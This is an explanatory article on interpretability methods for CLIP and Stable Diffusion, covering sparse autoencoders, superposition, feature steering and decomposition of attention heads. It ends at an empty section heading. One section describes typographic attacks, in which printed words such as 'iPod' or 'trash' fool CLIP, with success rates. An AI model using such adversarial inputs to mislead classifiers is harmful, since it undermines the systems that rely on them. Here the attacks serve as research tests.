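# Separating the Concepts Encoded in Vision-Language and Image-Generating Models

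## What does it mean to separate the concepts in a representation?

At each point in its computation, a neural network encodes an input, such as an image or a sentence, as a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the network's representation of the input at that point (many papers say "activation"). The representation of a photograph of a red car in the rain can encode the car, the colour and the weather together. A concept is anything a person can name or recognise in an input. Each number usually helps encode many concepts, so the car and the colour don't have separate numbers.

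Separating the concepts means rewriting the vector as a sum of simpler vectors, ideally one per concept, each with a coefficient for how strongly that concept is present. For the photograph, the ideal result would be something like 0.9 of "car", 0.6 of "red", 0.4 of "rain" and nothing else. An engineer can use such a list to check whether a classifier that seems to recognise cars actually responds to roads, or to remove one concept from an image generator's computation without changing the rest. Nobody knows the simpler vectors in advance, so a method has to discover them from the representations, and then somebody has to check that each vector corresponds to the concept it appears to represent.

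### The models

OpenAI's CLIP is a pair of networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, that output vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the pair on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

Training goes batch by batch. From N image–text pairs the encoders produce N image embeddings and N text embeddings, and the training program computes a similarity for every combination, N² in all. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

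$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, whatever their lengths. The loss measures how well these similarities identify which of the N texts in a batch came with each image, and which of the N images came with each text. It is high when the similarities give the right answers little probability, so training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. This contrast between true and false pairs gives contrastive training its name. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong texts.

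Their first attempt, which predicted each caption word by word, learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Replacing word prediction with matching images and captions made learning about four times more efficient again. The resulting model can classify images without further training. It embeds the image and a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a tabby cat", then chooses the class whose sentence lies closest to the image.

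The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between embeddings. Rotating all the image and text embeddings together leaves every similarity unchanged, so the loss gives no single coordinate a meaning. The loss also requires only that a picture and its caption be closer to each other than to the alternatives, so their embeddings need not coincide. In practice, image and text embeddings tend to lie in separate regions of the space, which is known as the modality gap.

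In CLIP, we can analyse the representations inside the image encoder as well as the final embedding. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a visual token. It also adds a class token, which collects information from the patches layer by layer. A final linear projection turns the class token into the embedding. Every token has a representation at every layer.

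Diffusion models generate images, and they learn to do so by undoing damage. During training a program adds random noise to a real image x₀. *On Conditioning the Input Noise for Controlled Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2022), labelled here as *On Conditioning the Input Noise for Controlled Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2022), gives the standard recipe, which in one line reads

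$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱₜ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows, so that the picture fades out while the noise takes over. The network sees the noisy image and learns to predict the noise in it.

To generate an image, a text encoder, often CLIP's own, first turns the prompt into vectors. The sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, it gives the network the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt vectors. The network predicts the noise, and the sampler removes some of it before the next step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved this loop from pixels into a smaller compressed space, the latent space, and added the prompt through cross-attention, a kind of layer in which each position of the image draws information from the words. Stable Diffusion uses this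 design. At each step, it commonly runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. This is called classifier-free guidance.

A single layer of such a model therefore produces a series of representations of an image, one for each denoising step. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) used a 50-step sampler on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gives each layer 50 representations per image. The coarse layout settles in the early steps and the detail in the late ones. The denoising network in older models is a convolutional U-Net, while many newer models, called diffusion transformers, use a transformer.

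Later sections also discuss two other kinds of model. A multimodal language model such as LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), passes an image through a vision encoder, converts the visual tokens into vectors that a language model can process alongside words, and answers in text. LLaVA's first version did this conversion with a single linear layer, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). A text-to-video generator applies the denoising loop to a whole clip, so that the frames fit the prompt and one another.

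### Concepts as directions

Most attempts at separation rest on an assumption about how a vector holds concepts in the first place. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, state it as follows: networks represent features of the input as directions in the space of activations. If concept i has the direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, then the representation is

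$$h=x_1W_1+x_2W_2+x_3W_3+\dots$$

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network stores concepts as directions in its representations. It concerns only how the network stores a concept, and recognizing a dog, for example, still takes many nonlinear layers. In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". One reason to expect such directions is that a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept in one step if it has a direction, and needs more steps if it does not.

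In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a set of word embeddings, solved 75% of one collection of such analogies but under 30% of a larger one. They also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version is false as stated, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in concentric layers. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that the feature in question is not one of those it covers.

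They propose testing specific versions of the hypothesis instead of asking whether it is true in general. A claim is testable once it specifies a model, a place in that model, a feature and a set of inputs. The test is whether a linear function of the representation predicts the feature within a stated error. The result can depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black pieces from white with only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence for a nonlinear code. But they distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as equivalent.

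Most of this evidence concerns language models. For vision, Lee and colleagues cite a test in which linear decoders predicted attributes such as an object's size and position from the second-to-last layer of two image classifiers, at rates significantly above chance. This is encouraging, but the test covers only a few attributes at one layer. A method that searches for directions will return directions even where the network has stored the concept as a circle, so a tidy-looking result does not prove that the assumption held.

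### Superposition

If concepts are directions, the simplest arrangement would give each concept its own coordinate. Researchers call a coordinate a neuron when the architecture singles it out, typically by applying an activation function to each coordinate separately. Some neurons in vision networks respond to one thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) mentions a neuron in a language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

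The leading explanation is superposition, in which a representation stores more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible because the concepts' directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves a related result for neural representations, that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even when a linear readout has to recover them. The drawback is interference, in which one active concept looks like a faint presence of others.

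For example, a model can store three concepts in two dimensions as vectors of length 1 at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any two of these vectors have a dot product of cos 120° = −0.5. We can read the concepts back by taking the dot product of the stored vector with each of the three directions and applying a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active concepts | Stored vector | Dot products | After ReLU |
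|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is active, the readout is perfect because the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading to half its true strength. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

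How much this matters depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of three concepts is independently present in half of all inputs, then four in seven of the inputs that contain any concept contain at least two, and the readout gets those wrong. If each is present in one input in a hundred, the share falls to about 1%. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. Real images are sparse in this sense, since most contain no dog, no rain and no watercolour.

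Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off when they trained a small network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, it never stored more than two. For three equally common and equally important features, they found that the best arrangement was the equilateral triangle from the example. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

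Superposition also explains why principal component analysis, the standard tool for simplifying vectors, does not separate the concepts. It finds perpendicular axes in order of how much the data vary along them, so it can never return more axes than there are dimensions. In the triangle, if the three concepts are independent and equally common, the data vary equally in every direction. Every pair of perpendicular axes then fits equally well, and variance alone cannot reveal the three concept directions.

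### Sparse autoencoders

Knowing that few concepts are active at once can reveal their strengths. In the second row of the table, strengths of (1, 1, 0) produce the stored vector, but so do (1.5, 1.5, 0.5) and any other triple made by adding the same number to all three strengths. Among the triples without negative entries, the true one has the fewest active concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to prefer solutions with few active concepts, and it has to learn the concepts' directions at the same time.

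An SAE is a small network that takes in a representation x with d numbers, converts it into m feature activations z, with m usually much larger than d, and rebuilds x from them. In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big)$$

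$$\hat x=W_{dec}\,z+b_{pre}$$

$$L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ, which pushes the SAE to leave most features at zero. Without this penalty, an SAE with so many features could copy its input without separating anything. The method uses no labels, so a "feature" here means a unit that the method found, which may or may not match a concept.

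The L1 penalty makes the SAE understate every active feature by a constant amount. If one feature of unit length should be active at strength a, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. Gao and colleagues avoid this with TopK, where the encoder keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, and training uses reconstruction error alone. The user chooses the number of active features directly instead of adjusting λ by trial and error. At the same sparsity, TopK also reconstructed better than the ReLU baseline.

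TopK uses k features for every input, whether it is a blank wall or a street market. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch, so only the average number of features per input is fixed. Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but apply it only when determining whether a feature is active, and they compute the feature's strength separately. JumpReLU SAEs zero every activation below a threshold and leave the rest unchanged. All of these methods keep the linear decoder and the assumption that concepts are directions. Their encoders are also shallow. In the triangle example, no single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can return the right strength for a concept whenever one or two concepts are active, although a search over possible combinations can.

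Another problem is that features can die, meaning they stop activating. A dead feature no longer contributes to the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't correct it. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures up to 90% of their features died. They cite an earlier SAE from another team in which 12 million of 34 million features were alive. They reduced the problem by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to model the error left by the live ones. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4, only 7% were dead.

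Papers usually summarise an SAE by two numbers. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the representations that the reconstruction recovers,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\sum\|x-\bar x\|^2}$$

with x̄ the mean representation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the mean every time. The other number is the count of active features per input, written L0. The two trade off against each other, so a comparison of explained variance is fair only at a similar L0. Typical counts also differ between kinds of model. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, found 300 to 700 active features for each image patch in CLIP, against 20 to 50 for each token in the language model GPT-2. A list of several hundred items for one patch is hardly the short description that the method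 promises.

High explained variance is not the goal either. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible activation its own feature, with only one active at a time, which would explain nothing. Which SAE scores higher can also depend on which variation one measures. Yeung and colleagues compared two SAEs on the denoising trajectories of Stable Diffusion. One recovered more of the raw activations (0.58 against 0.47), but the other recovered more of what changes unpredictably between steps (0.31 against 0.18).

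Another check is to put the reconstruction back into the model and test how well the model still works, though the result again depends on the measure used. With the 16-million-feature SAE inserted, GPT-4 scored 98.2% on a scale where zero is the score when the activations are wiped out. By another measure, its performance fell to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

### Finding, naming and testing a feature

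Training an SAE finds features, but it doesn't label them or show that the model uses them. Papers often conflate finding features, labeling them, and testing whether the model uses them, but each step needs its own evidence.

Finding a concept means obtaining a direction that helps rebuild the representations sparsely. The evidence for this is the two numbers above, along with some sign that the direction didn't arise by chance in one training run.

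Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images or texts that activate it most strongly. If they all show blond hair, the feature is named "blond hair". With CLIP, a program can search a vocabulary for the word whose text embedding fits the feature best, although the right word may not be on the list. Names also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a language-model feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well on an automatic test because it covered every case in which the feature was active, and the test gave little weight to the other uses of "stop", where the feature was inactive. This mistake is easy to make when looking only at the strongest examples. Catching it requires checking whether the feature also responds to other inputs that fit the name.

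Showing that a model uses a concept requires an intervention, as the limits of an older method, the linear probe, illustrate. A researcher collects inputs with and without the concept, labels them, and trains a linear classifier on the model's frozen representations. If the classifier succeeds, the concept is present in a form that a linear readout can recover. A probe tests for a specific, named concept, but it can find only concepts that somebody thought to label. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) identifies the need for labelled data and a separate classifier as the main drawback of probes. A probe's success also leaves open whether the model uses the information, so Lee and colleagues treat the formation of a representation and its use as two separate claims. Similarly, an SAE feature that activates reliably for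 dogs is evidence that the model has formed a representation of dogs, but not that the model uses it.

The usual intervention is steering, in which the researcher changes a feature's activation, lets the remaining layers run, and observes the output. Joseph and colleagues did this systematically in CLIP. They set one feature to a chosen strength in every patch and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of about 5,000 words, using a score that favours shifts concentrated on a few words. Of 12,000 features from one late layer, 1,322 passed their threshold, and about 100 could drive all the probability onto a single concept. A sample of features reached about 550 of the vocabulary's words, compared with about 50 for a comparable sample of neurons. This is good evidence that the SAE found ways to steer CLIP that its neurons do not provide.

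However, nearly nine in ten of the features failed the test, and it is not obvious why. Some may have no effect on the output. Others may act only in combination with others, or represent something the vocabulary has no word for. The intervention may also have caused some failures, since forcing a feature to an extreme value can put the network in a state that no real image would produce.

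## Why are CLIP and image generators used as test beds?

Much of the work on separating visual concepts uses CLIP or a text-to-image diffusion model. Interest in CLIP dates back to a 2021 discovery about its neurons.

### Multimodal neurons

In 2005, neuroscientists described human neurons that respond to one person, such as Halle Berry, whether the viewer sees a photograph, a drawing or the written name. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reported similar neurons in CLIP. One neuron near the end of a mid-sized CLIP image encoder responds to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". The paper compares it with a person detector from an older image classifier, which responds to photographed faces but barely to drawn faces or text. CLIP's text encoder is not involved, because the image encoder receives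 the word "spider" as pixels.

CLIP may represent Spider-Man in whatever form he appears because doing so helps it match pictures with captions, and people who caption pictures on the internet name celebrities, places and moods. Goh and colleagues also found neurons for regions of the world, emotions, art styles and brands. In a sample of 50 neurons from one layer, they judged 38 interpretable and nine polysemantic with recognisable parts, and could not interpret the other three.

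That result is surprisingly tidy for a network that supposedly stores its concepts in superposition. But they judged the neurons mainly by the images and words that activated them most, and a closer study of one neuron, associated with Africa, gave a more complicated picture. They labelled more than 400 images without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols. The far more common medium-strength activations were mostly responses to people's ethnicity, which a label based on the top images would have missed.

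Most concepts have no neuron of their own. CLIP recognises many more emotions than it has emotion neurons, so Goh and colleagues used sparse regression to write each emotion word as a short sum of neurons. "Jealous" came out as success plus grumpy, and "bored" as relaxed plus grumpy. They removed some neurons from these sums by hand. They then raised the activation of the top neuron in each sum while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the image's score for the emotion word went up. The sums also revealed ugly associations, such as a neuron for overweight people in "confident" and one for Asian culture in "pressured". Dictionary methods later automated this kind of analysis, using learned features instead of neurons.

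### Typographic attacks and other known faults

Writing the name of one thing on another can fool CLIP, as one might expect if the same neuron responds both to a thing and to its name. CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" label as an iPod. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that the model also classified a poodle with dollar signs over it as a piggy bank. Goh and colleagues called this a typographic attack.

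To measure it, they printed a word in the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack succeeded if it changed the most likely class to the target class. Before the attacks, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly. The results below are for linear classifiers trained on CLIP's representations.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
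| "trash" | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Dollar signs | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

They found the "shark" attack by trying out class names, and the other three by looking through CLIP's neurons for ones that seemed sensitive to text. The neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs. Predicting a failure from a neuron's description is better evidence for that description than a gallery of its top images, but it doesn't prove that the neuron causes the error. To test that, one would have to suppress the neuron and see whether CLIP then labels the dog correctly.

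Typographic attacks are therefore a clear test of a separation method. The researcher knows the cause of the error and the right answer, and can count how many images CLIP labels correctly again after suppressing the features for written text. The researcher also needs to measure how well CLIP still handles ordinary photographs and pictures in which the text matters, such as road signs.

Lin and colleagues list spurious correlations and poor handling of combinations among the problems that a better understanding of these models could reduce. A classifier might recognise cows by the grass behind them, which researchers can test with photographs of cows on beaches. A generator asked for a red cube and a blue sphere might swap the colours, and researchers can count how often it does.

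These tests are all limited to faults that were already known. A method could isolate "written text" perfectly and still leave hundreds of other concepts mixed together. Retraining CLIP on photographs with misleading labels might also reduce the error without separating any concepts, so fixing a fault is only indirect evidence of a good decomposition.

### What these models make easier

CLIP's text encoder can help to name what its image encoder represents. Goh and colleagues approximate the score that CLIP gives to an image and a text as

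$$\mathrm{logit}=\frac{x_{img}^{\top}\,W\,x_{text}}{\|x_{img}\|\,\|x_{text}\|}$$

where x_img holds the activations of the image encoder's last layer of neurons, x_text is the text embedding and W is a fixed matrix. Multiplying W by the embedding of "a photo of a dog" gives a weight for every image neuron, so typing a phrase produces a dog detector. One can also fix a neuron and search for the text that scores highest with it. For a neuron that responds to shocked faces, the search produced strings such as "omg!" followed by gibberish, though the published examples are a hand-picked selection.

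For most vision models, somebody has to supply such labels separately. The researcher Sonia Joseph describes a workaround in the forum post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, which is to train a small network to convert another model's embeddings into CLIP's. Joseph also warns that the labels then inherit CLIP's biases.

Even within CLIP, text labels have limits. The formula ignores where things are in the picture, and Goh and colleagues concede that the approximation is "somewhat extreme". According to Lin and colleagues, text explanations had mostly covered simple concepts such as colour and location, and nobody knew whether they would work for abstract ones such as physical laws.

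With an image generator, a researcher can see what an intervention does to a picture, whereas a classifier would return only a different set of probabilities. Suppose a feature seems to represent snow. The researcher generates two pictures from the same prompt and random noise, strengthening the feature only for the second. Any difference between the pictures is due to that change.

The picture still needs interpreting. If snow appears with bare trees and a grey sky, the feature may represent winter in general, or it may represent only snow and the rest of the network may have changed the scene to match. People also can't inspect tens of thousands of pictures by eye. If CLIP scores them instead, its errors affect the measurement.

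CLIP and Stable Diffusion are also cheaper to study than the largest models because they are much smaller, and anyone can download their weights. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) argues that interpreting the largest models is so expensive that the work is confined to industrial laboratories and others can rarely reproduce it. However, findings from CLIP and Stable Diffusion may not carry over to larger or newer models. Goh and colleagues struggled to produce clear feature visualisations (images optimised to activate a neuron) for the largest CLIP models and could not say why. Stable Diffusion 3 uses a transformer instead of the U-Net in earlier versions, and it combines several text encoders, so results from version 1.5 need checking again.

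Perhaps the strongest practical reason to study CLIP is that other systems contain it. Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder, and many multimodal language models use its image encoder. A defect in either encoder can affect the systems that use it. In *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rudman calls multimodal language models "shape-blind" because their vision encoders embed geometrically different shapes in the same regions of the representation space, a defect that skill with language cannot easily make up for.

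But the encoder is only part of such a system. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) describes neurons in a text-only transformer that respond to image content passed in from a vision encoder. Changing these neurons removed concepts from the model's captions. Part of the conversion from image to text therefore happens after the encoder, so analyzing CLIP alone would miss it.

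### From language models to vision

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) needed little change to work on images, because the vector for an image patch can take the place of the vector for a word. Researchers had already used SAEs extensively on language models, for example to find directions for concepts such as refusing a request. Lin and colleagues report that by 2024 several groups had trained SAEs on CLIP, and another had tried them on Whisper, a model that transcribes speech.

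Other tools, such as the logit lens, were harder to transfer. A language model's last layer converts a vector into probabilities for words. With the logit lens, researchers often apply that layer to earlier representations to see how a prediction develops. A vision transformer has no vocabulary, so its vectors can't be converted into word probabilities this way.

In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph and Nanda (2024) presented a substitute along with Prisma, an open-source library for recording and altering the activations of vision transformers. They took a network that classifies images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes and applied its final layer, which normally receives only the class token, to every patch. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, this method classified the patches showing the cat as "cat" and those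 showing the toilet as "toilet", although nobody had trained the network to locate objects. When applied to patch activations from earlier in the network, it classified the cat as a dog.

Some of the labels made no sense, such as "bagel" for the centre of a green apple. The final layer assigns one of its 1,000 classes to every patch, even when none fits, so a confident label can be an artefact of the method.

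In 2024, Prisma supported ordinary vision transformers, CLIP and a video transformer. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) describes a larger version with more than 75 models and more than 80 trained SAEs. Small groups can now start from a trained SAE and use their compute for experiments. But if many papers use the same few SAEs, a quirk of one training run can appear in all of them and be mistaken for an independently confirmed finding.

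### The dispute over vision research

Joseph and Nanda also wanted to recruit people to interpretability research on modalities other than language. They argued that this research was lagging behind while companies released models that handle images and video, and they called it crucial for safety.

One commenter found the word "crucial" odd because they thought nobody had yet done anything useful with mechanistic interpretability in any domain. They compared using it to urging engineers to plan fusion power plants for many countries before anyone had a working one. They accepted vision research as a reasonable way to diversify, but saw no reason why methods that succeeded on language should fail on images. They thought the main task was to show that the approach could work at all.

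Another commenter gave a different defence of research on images, arguing that some general lessons may be easier to learn there. An image generator is far smaller than a language model of comparable ability. Researchers can also construct realistic image tasks with a known best output. For example, an autoencoder should return the picture it received, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word in a sentence. Language also comes with ready-made categories, which researchers may mistakenly see in a model that organises things differently. Pictures contain a lot of structure that people recognise but have no words for.

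The post said that many language-model methods transfer cleanly to vision transformers, but that diffusion models would require more new thinking because they denoise an image repeatedly. A year later, Lin and colleagues similarly found that the core methods carried over without complex changes but often needed careful adaptation to reveal anything meaningful. For example, SAEs can be applied to CLIP, but they use far more active features for an image patch than for a token in GPT-2.

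This evidence supports the first commenter's view on whether methods transfer. It doesn't meet the demand for usefulness, because Lin and colleagues considered using SAEs to control multimodal models to be at an early stage, and noted that supervised methods still controlled models better.

The second commenter's argument about unnamed structure is a particular problem for CLIP. CLIP is convenient because text can label its features, but if images are worth studying for the structure that words don't capture, scoring features against a vocabulary will miss that structure.

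### What the test beds leave out

CLIP outputs a single vector for the whole image. If that vector were the sum of the image's concepts, a red cube with a blue sphere and a blue cube with a red sphere would have identical embeddings, since both sums contain red, blue, cube and sphere. Even an accurate list of concepts doesn't record which colour belongs to which object. The representations of individual patches keep more of this information, but CLIP's training compares the caption with the whole-image embedding.

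CLIP also processes images and text in separate encoders and compares only their outputs. In a multimodal language model, information from the image and the text mixes inside the same layers, and *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* argues that altering the activations from one modality may therefore have unpredictable effects on the combined representation. Experiments on CLIP's image encoder avoid this problem, so they can't show how to solve it.

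Image generators take text as input but don't reason in it. A researcher can strengthen "snow" and look for snow in the picture, but testing whether a model uses the snow in a photograph to infer that the roads are dangerous requires a model that answers questions. Images also make causal tests on such models harder. Causal tests on language models often compare two prompts that differ in a single word, whereas blurring part of a photograph or adding noise to it can change many things at once. Rudman blames the slow progress on multimodal models on the lack of effective ways to corrupt images.

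## Which parts of CLIP contribute which concepts?

In CLIP's vision transformer, each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds another vector to it. The image embedding is therefore the sum of the layers' contributions, and researchers can study each contribution separately without first training a sparse autoencoder.

### The embedding as a sum

Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP. The attention block has several heads working in parallel, and each head collects information from all the tokens, giving some more weight than others. The MLP processes every token separately. Only the class token reaches the output, so Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, wrote the embedding of an image I as

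$$e(I)=P\,z^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,a^l+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,m^l$$

where z⁰ is the class token's starting vector, aˡ and mˡ are what the attention block and the MLP of layer l add to it, and P is the final projection. They then split each attention term by head h and token i:

$$P\,a^l=\sum_{h}\sum_{i}c_{i,l,h},\qquad c_{i,l,h}=\alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

Here α is the weight the head gives to the token, and W is a fixed matrix the head applies to the token's vector z. Summing c over tokens gives one head's contribution, and summing it over layers and heads gives the contribution of one position in the image. Every term lies in CLIP's shared image-text space, so its dot product with the embedding of "a photo of a dog" measures how much that term raises or lowers the image's score for "dog".

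Before the final projection, CLIP rescales the class token by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Gandelsman and colleagues take this factor from the actual run and hold it fixed, which makes the split exact for that image. A position's contribution isn't quite that of the patch there, because by the late layers each token already contains information from the others.

To find out which terms matter, they used mean-ablation, which replaces a term with its average over many images so that it no longer carries information about the image in question. Ablating all the MLP terms together lowered the ImageNet accuracy of three CLIP models by only 1.1 to 3.2 points. Ablating the attention terms also made little difference until it reached the last four layers, where accuracy collapsed. They therefore focused on those four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L. An early layer contributes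 very little to the sum directly, but it may still be essential because the late heads use what it computed.

### Labelling the heads with text

Gandelsman and colleagues named each head's contribution with an algorithm called TextSpan, which works as follows:

1. Run many images through CLIP and record the head's contribution to each.
2. Embed a large pool of text descriptions with CLIP's text encoder, and keep only the part of each embedding that lies in the space of the head's outputs.
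3. Take the dot product of every description with every recorded contribution, and pick the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
4. Subtract the chosen direction from all the contributions and all the other descriptions.
5. Go back to step 3, until the list is long enough.

The subtraction prevents the list from filling up with synonyms. Suppose "dog" is chosen in the first round and "puppy" has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it. If the "puppy" vector had length 1 before the subtraction, its length afterward is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. Its dot products shrink accordingly, so "puppy" can be chosen in a later round only if the head's outputs vary a great deal along the remaining direction. The result resembles principal component analysis, except that each axis has a text description.

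The pool held 3,498 sentences written by ChatGPT. These are the top three descriptions for five of the heads in ViT-L:

| Layer and head | Top descriptions |
|---|---|
| 22, 1 | A semicircular arch; an isosceles triangle; an oval |
| 21, 11 | Photos from the Arizona desert; Alberta; Rio de Janeiro |
| 23, 10 | Six subjects; four people; the number 3 |
| 22, 8 | The letters V; F; D |
| 21, 4 | Dogs; a bridge; the letter R |

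The heads for shapes, places, counting and letters have very coherent themes, and other heads specialise in colours, textures or animals. The head in the last row has no obvious theme, and neither do many others. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack descriptions that fit them, or that some heads may make sense only in combination with others.

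The pool of sentences also makes heads with a clear theme look slightly more consistent than they are. After seeing the first results, the team asked ChatGPT for more sentences on the themes that had appeared, such as colours and letters. A head that responds to letters could then be matched with five descriptions of letters in a row, which could not happen for a head whose theme nobody had thought of.

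As a check, they replaced each head's contribution with its projection onto 60 descriptions and ablated everything else. ViT-L still classified 72.77% of ImageNet correctly, against 75.25% for the intact model. The small drop is not very surprising, because a head in ViT-L writes into a space of only about 64 dimensions, and 60 different directions cover nearly all of it. The ChatGPT sentences did better than common English words and random vectors at every list length they tried, which is more informative.

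### Searching by property and removing a background

If a head specialises in colour, two images with similar contributions from that head should have similar colours. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to search for images by one property at a time. For the same starting picture, searching with the colour head returned black-and-white objects, and searching with the counting head returned pictures of two objects. They present these results as examples and don't give an accuracy figure.

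The contribution of each position in the picture can also be scored against a text to produce a heatmap of where the score comes from. When these heatmaps were turned into object outlines for 4,276 ImageNet pictures, the outlines overlapped with human annotations by 54.5% on average, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method in the comparison. For a head that specialises in places, the positions that contributed to "Photo taken in Paris, France" were those showing the Eiffel Tower.

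Later work most often repeats an experiment on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Some waterbirds appear on land and some landbirds on water, and a model that relies on the background gets those wrong. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background. Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions, marked the heads that seemed to represent location, and mean-ablated those heads' direct contributions. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

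| Worst-group accuracy | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads removed | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The ViT-L result is strong evidence that the labels on those heads are roughly right, because it required no further training and the gain was 15 points larger than the best gain from removing random heads. The other two models improved much less. ViT-H, the largest of the three, was still less than 50% accurate on its worst group.

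In the middle row, removing ten random heads improved ViT-L by ten points, so a gain after an ablation doesn't prove that the label was correct. Some heads harm performance on a given task. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) reports removing the 144 heads of a smaller CLIP model one at a time, without considering what each head represented, and testing how well the model retrieved images and texts. Removing a single harmful head raised average recall by up to 1.2%.

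### Other vision transformers

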